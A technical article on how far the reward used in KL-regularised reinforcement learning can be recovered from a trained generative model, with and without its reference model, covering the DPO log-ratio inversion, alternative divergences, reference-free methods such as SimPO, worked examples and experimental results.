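# Identifiability of the rewards implicit in generative models, with and without a reference model

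## How a reward shapes a generative model

A generative model produces text, images or other data by drawing at random from a probability distribution learned from examples. The best-known kinds are language models, which write text, and diffusion models, which mostly make pictures. A model trained only on examples imitates them, which is often not what its developers want, so they add a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, a reward function gives each output a number, and training shifts probability towards the outputs with high numbers. The reward can be almost anything. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) rewarded an image generator for pictures that compress to a small file. In another run, the reward was the score from an aesthetics predictor fitted to 176,000 human ratings.

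Training a generative model on a reward changes each probability by an amount that depends on the reward, so the trained model contains information about the reward. How much of this information an outsider could recover from the probabilities is a question of identifiability, a term from statistics. The answer depends heavily on what else the outsider has, especially on whether they have the model from before the reward training. It also depends on the formula relating the reward to the probabilities.

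### Models as policies

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x, the action is the response y, and the policy π(y|x) is the probability of y given x. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Anyone who can read those token probabilities can therefore compute π(y|x) exactly for any response.

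A diffusion model starts from an image of pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps. At each step, a neural network takes the current noisy image and outputs a mean, and the sampler draws the next image from a normal distribution around that mean (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*). Black and colleagues describe two ways to treat this process as a policy. The finished image can count as one action given the prompt, much like a complete response, or each denoising step can count as an action, with a reward only on the last image. The choice matters in practice because the probability of a single step is easy to compute, while the probability of the finished image is hard to compute because it requires adding up the vast number of noise paths that could have produced that image.

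### The objective and its optimum

A policy that maximised the reward and nothing else would put all its probability on the single best-scoring output. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons to avoid this in language models: a learned reward is accurate only near the text that its makers fitted it to, and a model that collapses onto one answer loses its variety. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is ordinarily the same model before the reward training. For a given prompt the KL-regularised objective is

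J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses, using natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence from π_ref. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same objective covers training on human preferences and training on rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct, and only the source of r differs.

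The best policy under this objective has a closed form. Suppose that π may be any distribution over a finite set of responses, and that π_ref gives each of them some probability. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, both terms are averages over π, so they combine:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), which lets it move inside the logarithm:

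J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This is nearly a KL divergence. The trouble is that the quantity in square brackets does not sum to one over the responses, so it is not a distribution. Let Z be its sum,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

**π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).**

Substituting back gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum this way, and Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the identity for J(π) as a lemma. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, by differentiating J with respect to each probability under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, then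 solving.

Training multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is called tilting the reference. With β = 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by e, about 2.72. A smaller β makes the same reward difference change the odds more. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling both the reward and β gives the same policy. Levine (2018) similarly notes in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that the temperature in his objective can always be absorbed into the reward by rescaling it.

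Z(x) is the partition function, a term from statistical physics. *Learning When to Think* also writes it as the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference. It has the same value for every response to a given prompt. Computing the sum exactly is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. One can estimate it from samples, though Rafailov and colleagues say even that takes a lot of computation.

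### A small example

As an example, one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1. The reference model gives A a much higher probability than B or C, and the reward is highest for C.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.507 |
| B | 0.15 | 1 | 0.408 | 0.259 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.234 |
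| Sum | 1.00 | | Z ≈ 1.577 | 1.000 |

Training has raised C's share of responses from one in twenty to nearly one in four. But A is still by far the most likely output, even though it has the lowest reward of the three, because the trained probabilities depend on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities. It would therefore be a mistake here to infer that the model's most common output is the one its training rewarded most.

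This compromise maximizes the objective J. The trained policy has an average reward of 0.727 and a divergence of 0.271 from the reference, so J is 0.456, which equals log Z, as the identity requires. The unchanged reference would score 0.25. Always answering C would give the full reward of 2 but a divergence of log 20, about 3.00, so J would be about −1. With β = 10, the trained probabilities would be about 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06, close to the reference. With β = 0.1, the probability of C would exceed 99.9%.

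### When the reference is uniform

Much of the older theory uses an objective without a reference model. It adds β times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out a distribution is. This objective is equivalent to the KL-regularised one with a uniform reference, because if π_ref gives each of N responses probability 1/N, the policy's divergence from it is log N minus the entropy, and log N is constant. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/β), with no π_ref factor. With the rewards of the example, it would give 0.090 to A, 0.245 to B and 0.665 to C, which is very different from the policy in the table.

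Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions and notes that this loses no generality, since any other prior can be absorbed into the reward. In the notation above, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) equals exp([r(y) + β log π_ref(y)]/β). This is a harmless convenience when designing a training algorithm, but a problem when inferring the reward from the finished model, because a preference inherited from the reference and one created by the reward can produce identical probabilities.

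### How closely real training follows the formula

The formula describes an optimum, π_r, that real training only approaches. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) sample only some of the possible responses, score them with the reward and the KL penalty, adjust the model, and repeat. Many of these methods also optimise a stand-in for J, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* explicitly leaves out of its theory. How close a trained model gets to π_r is an empirical question.

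Sometimes the reference changes during training. In Zhang's method, for example, the penalty pulls the policy towards the recent checkpoint that generated the training data. The formula holds for each improvement step relative to that step's checkpoint, but this does not imply that the final model is the original model tilted by the original reward with a single step's β.

The same result applies in principle to diffusion models, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) states the objective and the tilted optimum for outputs of any kind. But penalising the denoising steps is not equivalent to penalising the distribution of finished images. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual penalty leads to a biased result if the distribution of the starting noise stays fixed. Training can tilt the distribution of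 images produced from a given starting noise, but it cannot shift probability from one starting noise to another. In the extreme case, where the sampler adds no noise along the way, the starting noise fully determines the image and fine-tuning with the penalty has no effect.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues solve this problem with a particular "memoryless" noise schedule, which makes the finished image independent of the starting noise. Uehara and colleagues prove that fine-tuning does reach the tilted distribution if it optimises the starting distribution as well as the steps. Language models do not have this problem because they have no starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also observe that most earlier reward training of diffusion models largely ignored the base model. The formula does not describe the results of such training.

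### What it means to identify a reward

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would narrow it down to a single value. It is partially identifiable if unlimited data would still leave several candidates. Candidates that produce exactly the same data form an equivalence class. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) formalises this for rewards. It treats a data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to what the observer gets, such as a policy or a set of preferences. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The reward is identifiable up to a set of transformations if two rewards are equivalent exactly when one of those transformations turns one into the other.

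Suppose a customer at a café orders coffee rather than tea on 73% of mornings, and the probability of each order is proportional to the exponential of its utility, the economist's measure of how much someone values a thing. Then coffee is worth about one unit more than tea. The utilities could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100, and observing more mornings would not settle which. Utility is therefore identifiable only up to an added constant. The café can decide which drink to stock more of without knowing the constant, but it cannot tell from these orders whether the customer would rather have stayed at home.

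Applied to pairs of responses, the same rule is the Bradley-Terry model, the most common assumption about how people compare the outputs of language models. The probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))], which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With the rewards of the running example, people would prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73%, and C to A 88%. Developers who train on human preferences typically collect many comparisons and fit a reward function that makes them as probable as possible. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, and prove that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences. So a reward learned from comparisons has no meaningful level for any prompt even before training begins, and it would be unreasonable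 to expect to recover one from a trained model.

Suppose someone has the trained policy from the example, with probabilities 0.507, 0.259 and 0.234, and wants to infer the rewards behind it. If they also have the reference, with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, they can try to invert the formula, which raises the question of how much about the rewards this recovers. With the trained policy alone, it is not obvious that they can infer anything about the rewards. In an intermediate case, they lack the true reference but have some other model q, perhaps an earlier release or another developer's model, and it is unclear what comparing the trained policy with q would measure.

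## What a model and its training reference determine

Someone who has both the trained policy and its training reference can run the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking the logarithm of π_r = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z and solving for the reward gives

**r(x,y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).**

The first term is the log-ratio reward, which anyone can compute from the two models' token probabilities. The second is not computable, because Z(x) is a sum that depends on the unknown rewards. But this term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to that prompt.

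Rafailov and colleagues built a training method on this cancellation. The Bradley-Terry model needs only reward differences, so they put the log-ratio reward in place of r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts π until this expression makes the recorded human preferences as probable as possible. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

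### The equivalence classes

Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same preferences, and a second lemma from Rafailov and colleagues shows that they also have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies both π_ref exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the policy does not change.

The converse of the second lemma follows from the inverted formula. If r and r′ have the same optimal policy, subtracting the formula for r′ from the formula for r cancels the log-ratios and leaves r − r′ = β log Z(x) − β log Z′(x), which depends only on the prompt. So as long as the premises hold, a policy and its reference identify the reward up to a prompt-dependent constant.

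The DPO paper's main theorem is that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class gives this log-ratio reward, with π = π_r. A further proposition shows that each class contains only one such reward. Suppose the log-ratio rewards of two policies π and π′ were in the same class and differed by f(x), a function of the prompt alone. Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sides are probabilities, so summing over responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), and f(x) must be zero. DPO can therefore represent every equivalence class using only log-ratio rewards. The log-ratio reward is the member of its class whose partition function equals 1, a convenient convention that has no connection to the level of the reward a developer might have used.

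### Inverting the example

With β = 1, the log-ratio rewards of A, B and C in the running example are −0.456, 0.544 and 1.544, computed from unrounded probabilities. B's reward is 1 higher than A's, and C's is 1 higher than B's, as in the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. But each value is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 0.456. True rewards of 100, 101 and 102 would have produced the same trained policy and therefore the same log-ratio rewards.

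A could have had a positive reward despite its negative log-ratio. Probabilities sum to one, so if training raises the probability of some responses, it must lower the probability of others, and those get negative log-ratios.

Log-ratios can misrank responses to different prompts. Suppose the training also included a second prompt on which every response earned a reward of 5. Because the rewards are equal, the optimal policy matches the reference on that prompt and every log-ratio is zero. Ranking by log-ratio would then put C, at 1.544, above every response to the second prompt, even though C earned 2 and they all earned 5. Differences between log-ratios within a prompt can still be compared across prompts, provided β was the same. They show that the choice of response affected the reward more on the first prompt than on the second.

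Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, reaches the same limit from Bayesian statistics. He studies KL-regularised updates that are also exact Bayesian updates, where evidence turns a prior over actions into a posterior. The prior and posterior determine the differences in incentive between actions within one context, but setting the absolute level requires a calibration convention. For a language model, knowing the true reward of one response to each prompt would be enough. If the developers always gave an empty response zero reward, for instance, one could shift each prompt's log-ratios until the empty response scored zero.

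### Does computing the partition function help?

Computing β log Z(x), the only missing term, requires the rewards one is trying to recover, because Z(x) is an average of exp(r/β). Even developers who have the rewards would find this average hard to estimate, because rare high rewards dominate it. For rewards with a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples.

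QRPO gets around this by replacing the reward of a response with its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If the original rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The partition function then has the same known value for every prompt, β(exp(1/β) − 1). With β = 0.1 this is about 2,203, and β log Z is 0.770. An outsider who knew that the developers had used this method could add 0.770 to any log-ratio reward to get the quantile reward, including its level.

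This restores the level of the quantile but not the level of the original reward, which the method discards before training begins. A quantile of 0.9 means that a response beats 90% of the reference's answers to that prompt, and those answers may all be excellent or all be terrible. The method also discards the original gaps between rewards. In the running example, A, B and C have quantiles of 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00, so the two equal gaps of 1 become 0.15 and 0.05. (With only three possible rewards, Z would again depend on the prompt, a case that Matrenok and colleagues treat separately.) The quantiles are also coarse in practice. For their main comparison on one dataset, Matrenok and colleagues estimated each quantile from a single random reference answer, so it shows only whether the response scored at least as high as that answer.

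They also describe an earlier method, DRO, that learns the partition function separately alongside the policy. Someone with the learned values could recover the levels, to the extent that the values are accurate, but an outsider with only the two models does not have them.

### Policies that are not optimal

All of this assumes that the trained policy is the exact optimum, which it rarely is. The inversion still returns something. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows, any policy is the optimum for its own log-ratio reward, and this reward keeps changing as training proceeds. The question is how it relates to the reward that the developers used. For a policy π that differs from the optimum π_r,

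β log(π/π_ref) = r − β log Z(x) + β log(π/π_r).

The last term is an error that varies between responses, so it does not cancel in differences. Averaged over the policy's responses, it equals β KL(π ‖ π_r). By the earlier identity for J(π), which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states, this average is how far the policy falls short of the objective's maximum.

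A policy can come close to maximizing the objective J while its log-ratio gaps are still far from the true gaps. Suppose training in the running example stopped early, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14. J is then 0.410, close to its maximum of 0.456, but the log-ratio gaps are 0.54 and 0.69, while the true gaps are both 1. Errors can be much larger still on responses that the policy rarely gives, because those errors hardly affect the average.

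DPO is particularly prone to reward errors because its loss may not determine where the probability taken from a rejected response goes. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers a finite dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy flexible enough to set each response's probability separately. If the only judgement is that C beats A, the best fit is that C always beats A, which requires an infinite reward gap. DPO therefore drives the probability of A towards zero for any β, and β only affects how fast. The loss does not determine how B and C share that probability. A policy that gives A almost nothing, B 99.9% and C 0.1% still fits the judgement well. Its log-ratio rewards are about 1.90 for B and −3.91 for C, so B appears to beat C by 5.8, although nobody compared them and C has the higher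 true reward. Fisch and colleagues propose fitting the log-ratio differences to those of a separate reward model. If that fit succeeds, the inversion returns the reward model's differences.

Reward differences can also disappear from the log-ratio when the policy is optimal. Zhang notes that the tilted formula can fail when a model uses tools with random results, because the formula would change the probabilities of outcomes that the policy does not control. For example, a model that asks a tool to flip a coin and earns 1 for heads and 0 for tails cannot make heads more likely, so both transcripts have the same log-ratio despite their different rewards. The same problem occurs in a diffusion model when training cannot change the distribution of the starting noise.

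### An unknown scale

Only r/β enters the formula for the optimum, so someone who does not know β can recover only r/β, up to a constant for each prompt. That is enough to determine the order of the responses and the ratios of the gaps between their rewards. In the running example, C's lead over A is still twice B's lead over A. But rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 with β = 0.01 would produce the same policy, so someone who does not know β cannot tell whether the leads are large in the developers' units.

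A published β may not be enough to determine the reward's scale, because β enters the optimum differently in different algorithms. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that the optimum of DiffusionNFT, a method for training image generators, is the old model multiplied by exp(2r/β). The log-ratio must therefore be multiplied by β/2 to match the reward's scale.

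By the same analysis, updating the reference during training makes the tilt accumulate. If each of k rounds starts from the previous round's policy, uses it as the reference, and reaches the optimum for the same reward, the final policy is the original model tilted by exp(kr/β). Multiplying the log-ratio between the last and first models by β would then overstate every reward gap by a factor of k. According to Matrenok and colleagues, Meta trained its Llama 3 models with several rounds of DPO at β = 0.1 and updated the reference each time, though the reward may have changed between rounds.

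The scale can even vary from prompt to prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with large groups this amounts to dividing the reward by its standard deviation on that prompt. The effective β is then larger on prompts where rewards vary more, so an outsider can no longer compare reward gaps across prompts. With groups of two, the higher-reward response gets +1 and the other gets −1 regardless of the margin, so rewards of 0, 1 and 100 for three possible responses train the same policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

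### Responses with zero probability

The theorem requires the reference to give every response positive probability. If the reference gives a response probability zero, so does the optimal policy, however high the reward. The log-ratio is then undefined, and the models contain no information about that response's reward. A language model's final layer gives every token a positive probability, so the condition usually holds formally. In practice, some responses have probabilities so small that training never samples them. Their log-ratios are defined, but reflect how the network happened to generalise from the responses sampled in training.

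An infinite set of responses also requires that Z(x) be finite. Suppose the reference stops after n tokens with probability 2^(−n), and the reward is 1 per token with β = 1. Then Z is the sum of (e/2)^n over all n, which is infinite. Making responses longer always adds more reward than divergence penalty, so there is no optimal policy from which to recover the reward. A limit on response length removes this problem.

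### Other penalties

The logarithm in the inversion comes from the particular penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), usually called the reverse KL divergence. Other penalties give other formulas. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, consider f-divergences, which average a convex function f(u) of the probability ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the reference's responses. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero, with a multiplier λ(x) to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives

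r(x,y) = β f′(u) + λ(x).

The prompt constant is still unknown, but f′(u) replaces the logarithm. Wang and colleagues prove this for a positive reference and an f′ that is invertible and undefined at zero. The last condition keeps every response's probability above zero.

| Penalty | Reward, up to a prompt constant |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref) | β log u |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π) | −β/u |
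| Jensen-Shannon | β log(u/(1+u)) |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | −β u^(−α)/α |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | β(u + log u) |

Developers might choose one of these divergences to keep a model's outputs varied. When Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between assistant replies, training with reverse KL gave the highest accuracy (67%, against 54% for forward KL) but the least diverse outputs.

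If a model was trained with a different penalty from the table, the ordinary log-ratio still orders the responses to a prompt correctly, because f′ increases with u, but it distorts the gaps between their rewards. If the running example had used forward KL with β = 1, the trained probabilities would be about 0.380, 0.136 and 0.484, and the log-ratio gaps would be 0.65 and 2.37. Using −1/u instead gives the correct gaps of 1 and 1.

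Forward KL matters because of GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's penalty, though designed to estimate KL(π ‖ π_ref), behaves like KL(π_ref ‖ π) where training settles. The inversion should then use −β/u, and it returns the expected normalised advantage, up to a constant. Vojnovic and Yun also show that replacing the penalty with the true reverse KL and dropping the division by the standard deviation would restore the ordinary tilted optimum.

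A pure chi-squared penalty, which averages ½(u − 1)², breaks the inversion differently. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) points out that its optimum can give zero probability to responses that the reference produces. In the running example with β = 0.2, the optimal probabilities are 0 for A, 0.5625 for B and 0.4375 for C. Multiplying u by β recovers the reward gap of 1 between C and B, but shows only that A's reward is at least 0.75 below B's, when the true gap is 1. The paper adds a KL term to the penalty to keep every probability positive, which leads to the last row of the table. Total variation, another f-divergence, is worse because its f′ takes only two values and has no inverse.

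### Extra terms in the objective

Training often optimises more than one thing. If the objective contains a second reward g, the log-ratio recovers only the sum r + g, up to a prompt constant, and the two models alone are not enough to separate r from g. In the running example, suppose g is 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The total is then 1 for every response, so the optimal policy equals the reference and every log-ratio is zero, even though the developers used two rewards.

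Separating the rewards in a weighted sum requires outside knowledge. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, train models on such sums, combining, for example, a reward for helpfulness with one for harmlessness. The log-ratio of a trained model to its reference gives the weighted sum. Someone who knows the weights and all the rewards but one can recover the last reward by subtracting the known part and dividing by the remaining weight. Any error in the rewards assumed to be known carries over into the result, and a small remaining weight magnifies it.

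An extra term in the objective can also depend on the policy. If the objective includes a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, setting the derivative to zero gives r = (β + τ) log π − β log π_ref, again up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The ordinary log-ratio reward then equals r − τ log π plus a constant, so it overstates the reward of responses that the trained policy rarely gives, relative to others. Dividing by the wrong reference q also distorts the reward, by adding β log(π_ref/q).

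## What a single model determines when no reference is given

Someone who has only the trained policy must supply a reference before inverting the formula for the optimum. If they can choose any reference, the policy does not rule out any reward.

### Every reward fits some reference

Take a policy π that gives every response positive probability, and pick any reward r. Then define a reference by dividing out the tilt that r would have produced:

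π_ref(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(−r(x,y)/β) / W(x), where W(x) = Σ π(y|x) exp(−r(x,y)/β).

Training on r against the reference π(y|x)exp(−r/β)/W(x) multiplies each probability by exp(r/β). This cancels the factor exp(−r/β) and leaves π(y|x)/W(x), which normalizes to π(y|x). So for any r, π is the optimal policy under the corresponding reference. The argument needs only the formula for the optimum and a finite W(x), which is guaranteed when the set of responses is finite.

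In the running example, with β = 1, each row of this table leads to the same trained policy of 0.507, 0.259 and 0.234:

| Rewards of A, B, C | Reference probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (the true rewards) | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.507, 0.259, 0.234 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.172, 0.239, 0.589 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 0.662, 0.338, 0.00001 |

The second row describes a model that was never trained on a reward, so the probabilities do not determine whether there was one. The third row reverses the true order. More samples from the model would not help, because the rows give exactly the same probabilities, and neither would knowing β. More prompts would not help either, since one can construct a reference for each prompt separately.

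This ambiguity is much larger than the unknown prompt constant that remains when the reference is known. It resembles the problem of inferring a person's goals without knowing how rationally they act. The closest published statement is probably Levine's remark that a non-uniform prior can be absorbed into the reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) repeats this remark. Both papers use it to simplify a derivation, and neither states what it implies for inferring rewards.

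One might object that real references are not arbitrary. They are language models trained on text, and the last row of the table needs a reference that produces C about once in 72,000 attempts, which might be implausible for that response. Restricting the reference does restrict the reward, because for any two responses to a prompt

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] − β log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)].

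Suppose an outsider knows only that C was less than a tenth as likely as A before training. Then C's reward must exceed A's by more than 1.53, which is a useful lower bound on the true gap of 2. But the bound requires information about the reference that π does not contain, and this information is hard to get for long responses. If two answers of 100 tokens differ by 0.2 per token in average log-probability, their total log-probabilities differ by 20, and few people could guess that difference by reading the answers.

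### Assuming a uniform reference

A common way to restrict the reference is to assume that it is uniform, which turns the KL-regularised objective into the entropy-regularised one. Inverting its optimum gives

r(x,y) = β log π(y|x) + β log Z(x).

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) notes the same equivalence for sequences of decisions.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) proves that every equivalence class of rewards contains one of the form β log π. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) also proves that each class contains only one such reward. The proofs follow those for DPO, with a constant in place of π_ref. So if the reference was uniform, the policy alone identifies the reward up to an additive term that depends only on the prompt.

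These theorems are not evidence for the assumption, because every policy with full support, including one trained without rewards, is optimal for its own log-probabilities under a uniform reference. For example, applying the formula to the running example's reference model gives A a reward 2.77 higher than C's, even though that model has had no reward training.

The trained policy's log-probabilities are −0.679 for A, −1.353 for B and −1.451 for C. They rank A above B above C, the reverse of the true order, because they still reflect how likely each response was before training. A started 16 times as likely as C, so its log-probability was higher by log 16, or 2.77. C's true reward is 2 higher than A's, and training reduced A's lead by exactly that amount, leaving A 0.77 ahead. Measuring this reduction requires both models.

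The reversal depends on β. If β were below about 0.60, the trained probabilities would rank all three responses correctly. With β = 0.1, the uniform assumption would give reward gaps of 0.83 and 0.89, fairly close to the true gaps of 1. So the assumption causes little error if the penalty was weak and training reached the optimum, but an outsider cannot check either condition from the probabilities.

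For language models, it is also unclear what "uniform" should mean. A uniform distribution over complete responses requires a length limit and gives a 500-token response the same probability as a 5-token one. If a model instead picks each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, each extra token divides the response's probability by 50,000. Using this model as the reference therefore adds log 50,000, about 10.8, to the inferred reward for each token.

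Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −10, and another has 30 tokens and a log-probability of −15. With β = 1, the shorter response has the higher implicit reward by 5 if the reference is uniform over responses, but the longer one has the higher reward by about 211 if the reference is uniform over tokens.

### Training methods that use no reference

Reading a reward from log-probabilities alone makes more sense if the model was trained without a reference. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) designed SimPO, the best-known method of this kind, as a simpler alternative to DPO. They point out that a DPO-trained model generates text from its own probabilities, without the reference, so a response can have a higher log-ratio than another and still be less likely. In their experiments, average log-probability per token reversed the order of almost half the training pairs that the log-ratio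 ranked correctly.

SimPO scores a response by this average and fits the scores to human preferences:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( (β/|y₁|) log π(y₁|x) − (β/|y₂|) log π(y₂|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

Dividing by length matters because each token lowers the total log-probability. Without the division, training has to inflate the probabilities of long responses whenever people prefer them to short ones. When Meng and colleagues removed it, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced long, repetitive text, and the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. For the two responses above, the averages are −1 and −0.5, so SimPO scores the longer one higher.

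The margin distorts the sizes of reward gaps. Suppose people follow the Bradley-Terry model and compare the same two responses many times. With γ = 0, the best-fitting score gap equals the true reward gap. With γ = 1, a true gap of 1 becomes a score gap of 1.65, and a true gap of 2 becomes 2.88. Two gaps of 1.65 add up to 3.30, not 2.88, so no scores can fit all three pairs of the running example exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons and a known β, the average log-probabilities of a SimPO-trained model would not recover the rewards exactly.

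Çağatan and Akgün derive the core of SimPO from the entropy-regularised objective. As in DPO, the partition function cancels when two responses are compared, leaving the difference in β log π. They state that the division by length and the margin are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. Their uniqueness theorem therefore covers β log π but not the score that SimPO uses.

Other methods fit other scores, several of which Meng and colleagues list side by side:

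| Method | Score that training fits to preferences |
|---|---|
| DPO | β log(π/π_ref) |
| R-DPO | β log(π/π_ref) + α\|y\| |
| CPO | β log π |
| SimPO | (β/\|y\|) log π |
| ORPO | log(p/(1−p)), where log p = (1/\|y\|) log π |

CPO and ORPO also train the model to imitate the preferred responses. In *Triple Preference Optimization*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) similarly combine β log π with imitation of a third, "gold" response, arguing that the entropy objective alone limits how well the model learns preferred responses. Imitation makes the inversion less reliable because it raises the probability of the chosen text no matter how slightly people preferred it.

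An outsider therefore needs to know which method the developers used. The output probabilities do not reveal it, because any policy gives well-defined scores under every row of the table once one picks a reference for the rows that need one. There may be statistical hints. On held-out data, Meng and colleagues found a correlation between average log-probability and response length of 0.34 after SimPO, 0.59 after DPO and 0.82 after SimPO without the division by length. But SimPO's correlation was similar to that of the model before preference training, so a low correlation could result from either SimPO or no preference training.

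Papers that use these scores differ on whether to include a reference model. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, scores DPO-trained models by the log-ratio, which requires both the model and its reference. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) uses average log-probability as the reward of any language model, based on an argument about the model's logits. Without assumptions about how the model was trained, that argument cannot be used to distinguish a reward from a pattern learned from text.

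Even if we know that the developers used SimPO, the model they started from still affects what we can infer. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate. A policy that has barely moved keeps most of the starting model's frequencies, so its average log-probabilities reflect those frequencies as well as the preferences, even though the objective contains no reference.

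### Experiments with and without a reference

Liu and colleagues measured how much the reference affects the ranking of real responses. They took two language models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Tulu 2, that had already learned to follow instructions by imitation. They then trained them with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored. On held-out pairs, they checked how often the preferred response had the higher log-ratio, and how often it had the higher probability:

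| β | Mistral, log-ratio | Mistral, probability | Tulu 2, log-ratio | Tulu 2, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 43.5% | | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

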